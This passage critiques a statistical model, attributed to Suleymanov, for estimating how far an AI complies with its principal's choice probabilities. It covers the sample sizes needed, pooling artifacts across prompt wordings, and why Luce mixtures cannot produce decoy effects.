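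Suleymanov proves the result but does not test it on any model. Estimating compliance would take a lot of data. The violation in the example is a shift of only 0.13 nats, which would take about 4,400 answers per menu to detect reliably. Even with that many answers, and even if the experimenter knew the principal's probabilities exactly, the 95% interval for compliance would run from about 0.34 to 0.66.

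A more serious problem is that pooling answers from different wordings can produce the same pattern, and someone using the formula could then mistake the violation for a conflict with the principal. Suleymanov's model requires every pair of menus that violates IIA to give the same value for compliance, up to sampling error, so if the values differ, the model doesn't fit.

A mixture of two Luce choosers always satisfies regularity, so it can't produce the decoy effects in the hiring study. It also can't produce most of the shift that Jev showed when the added label was unrelated. Mixing can barely move the odds when neither the principal nor the AI would choose C. To estimate compliance, an experimenter therefore needs a C that the principal or the AI would often choose, whereas the cleanest IIA tests use one that neither would.
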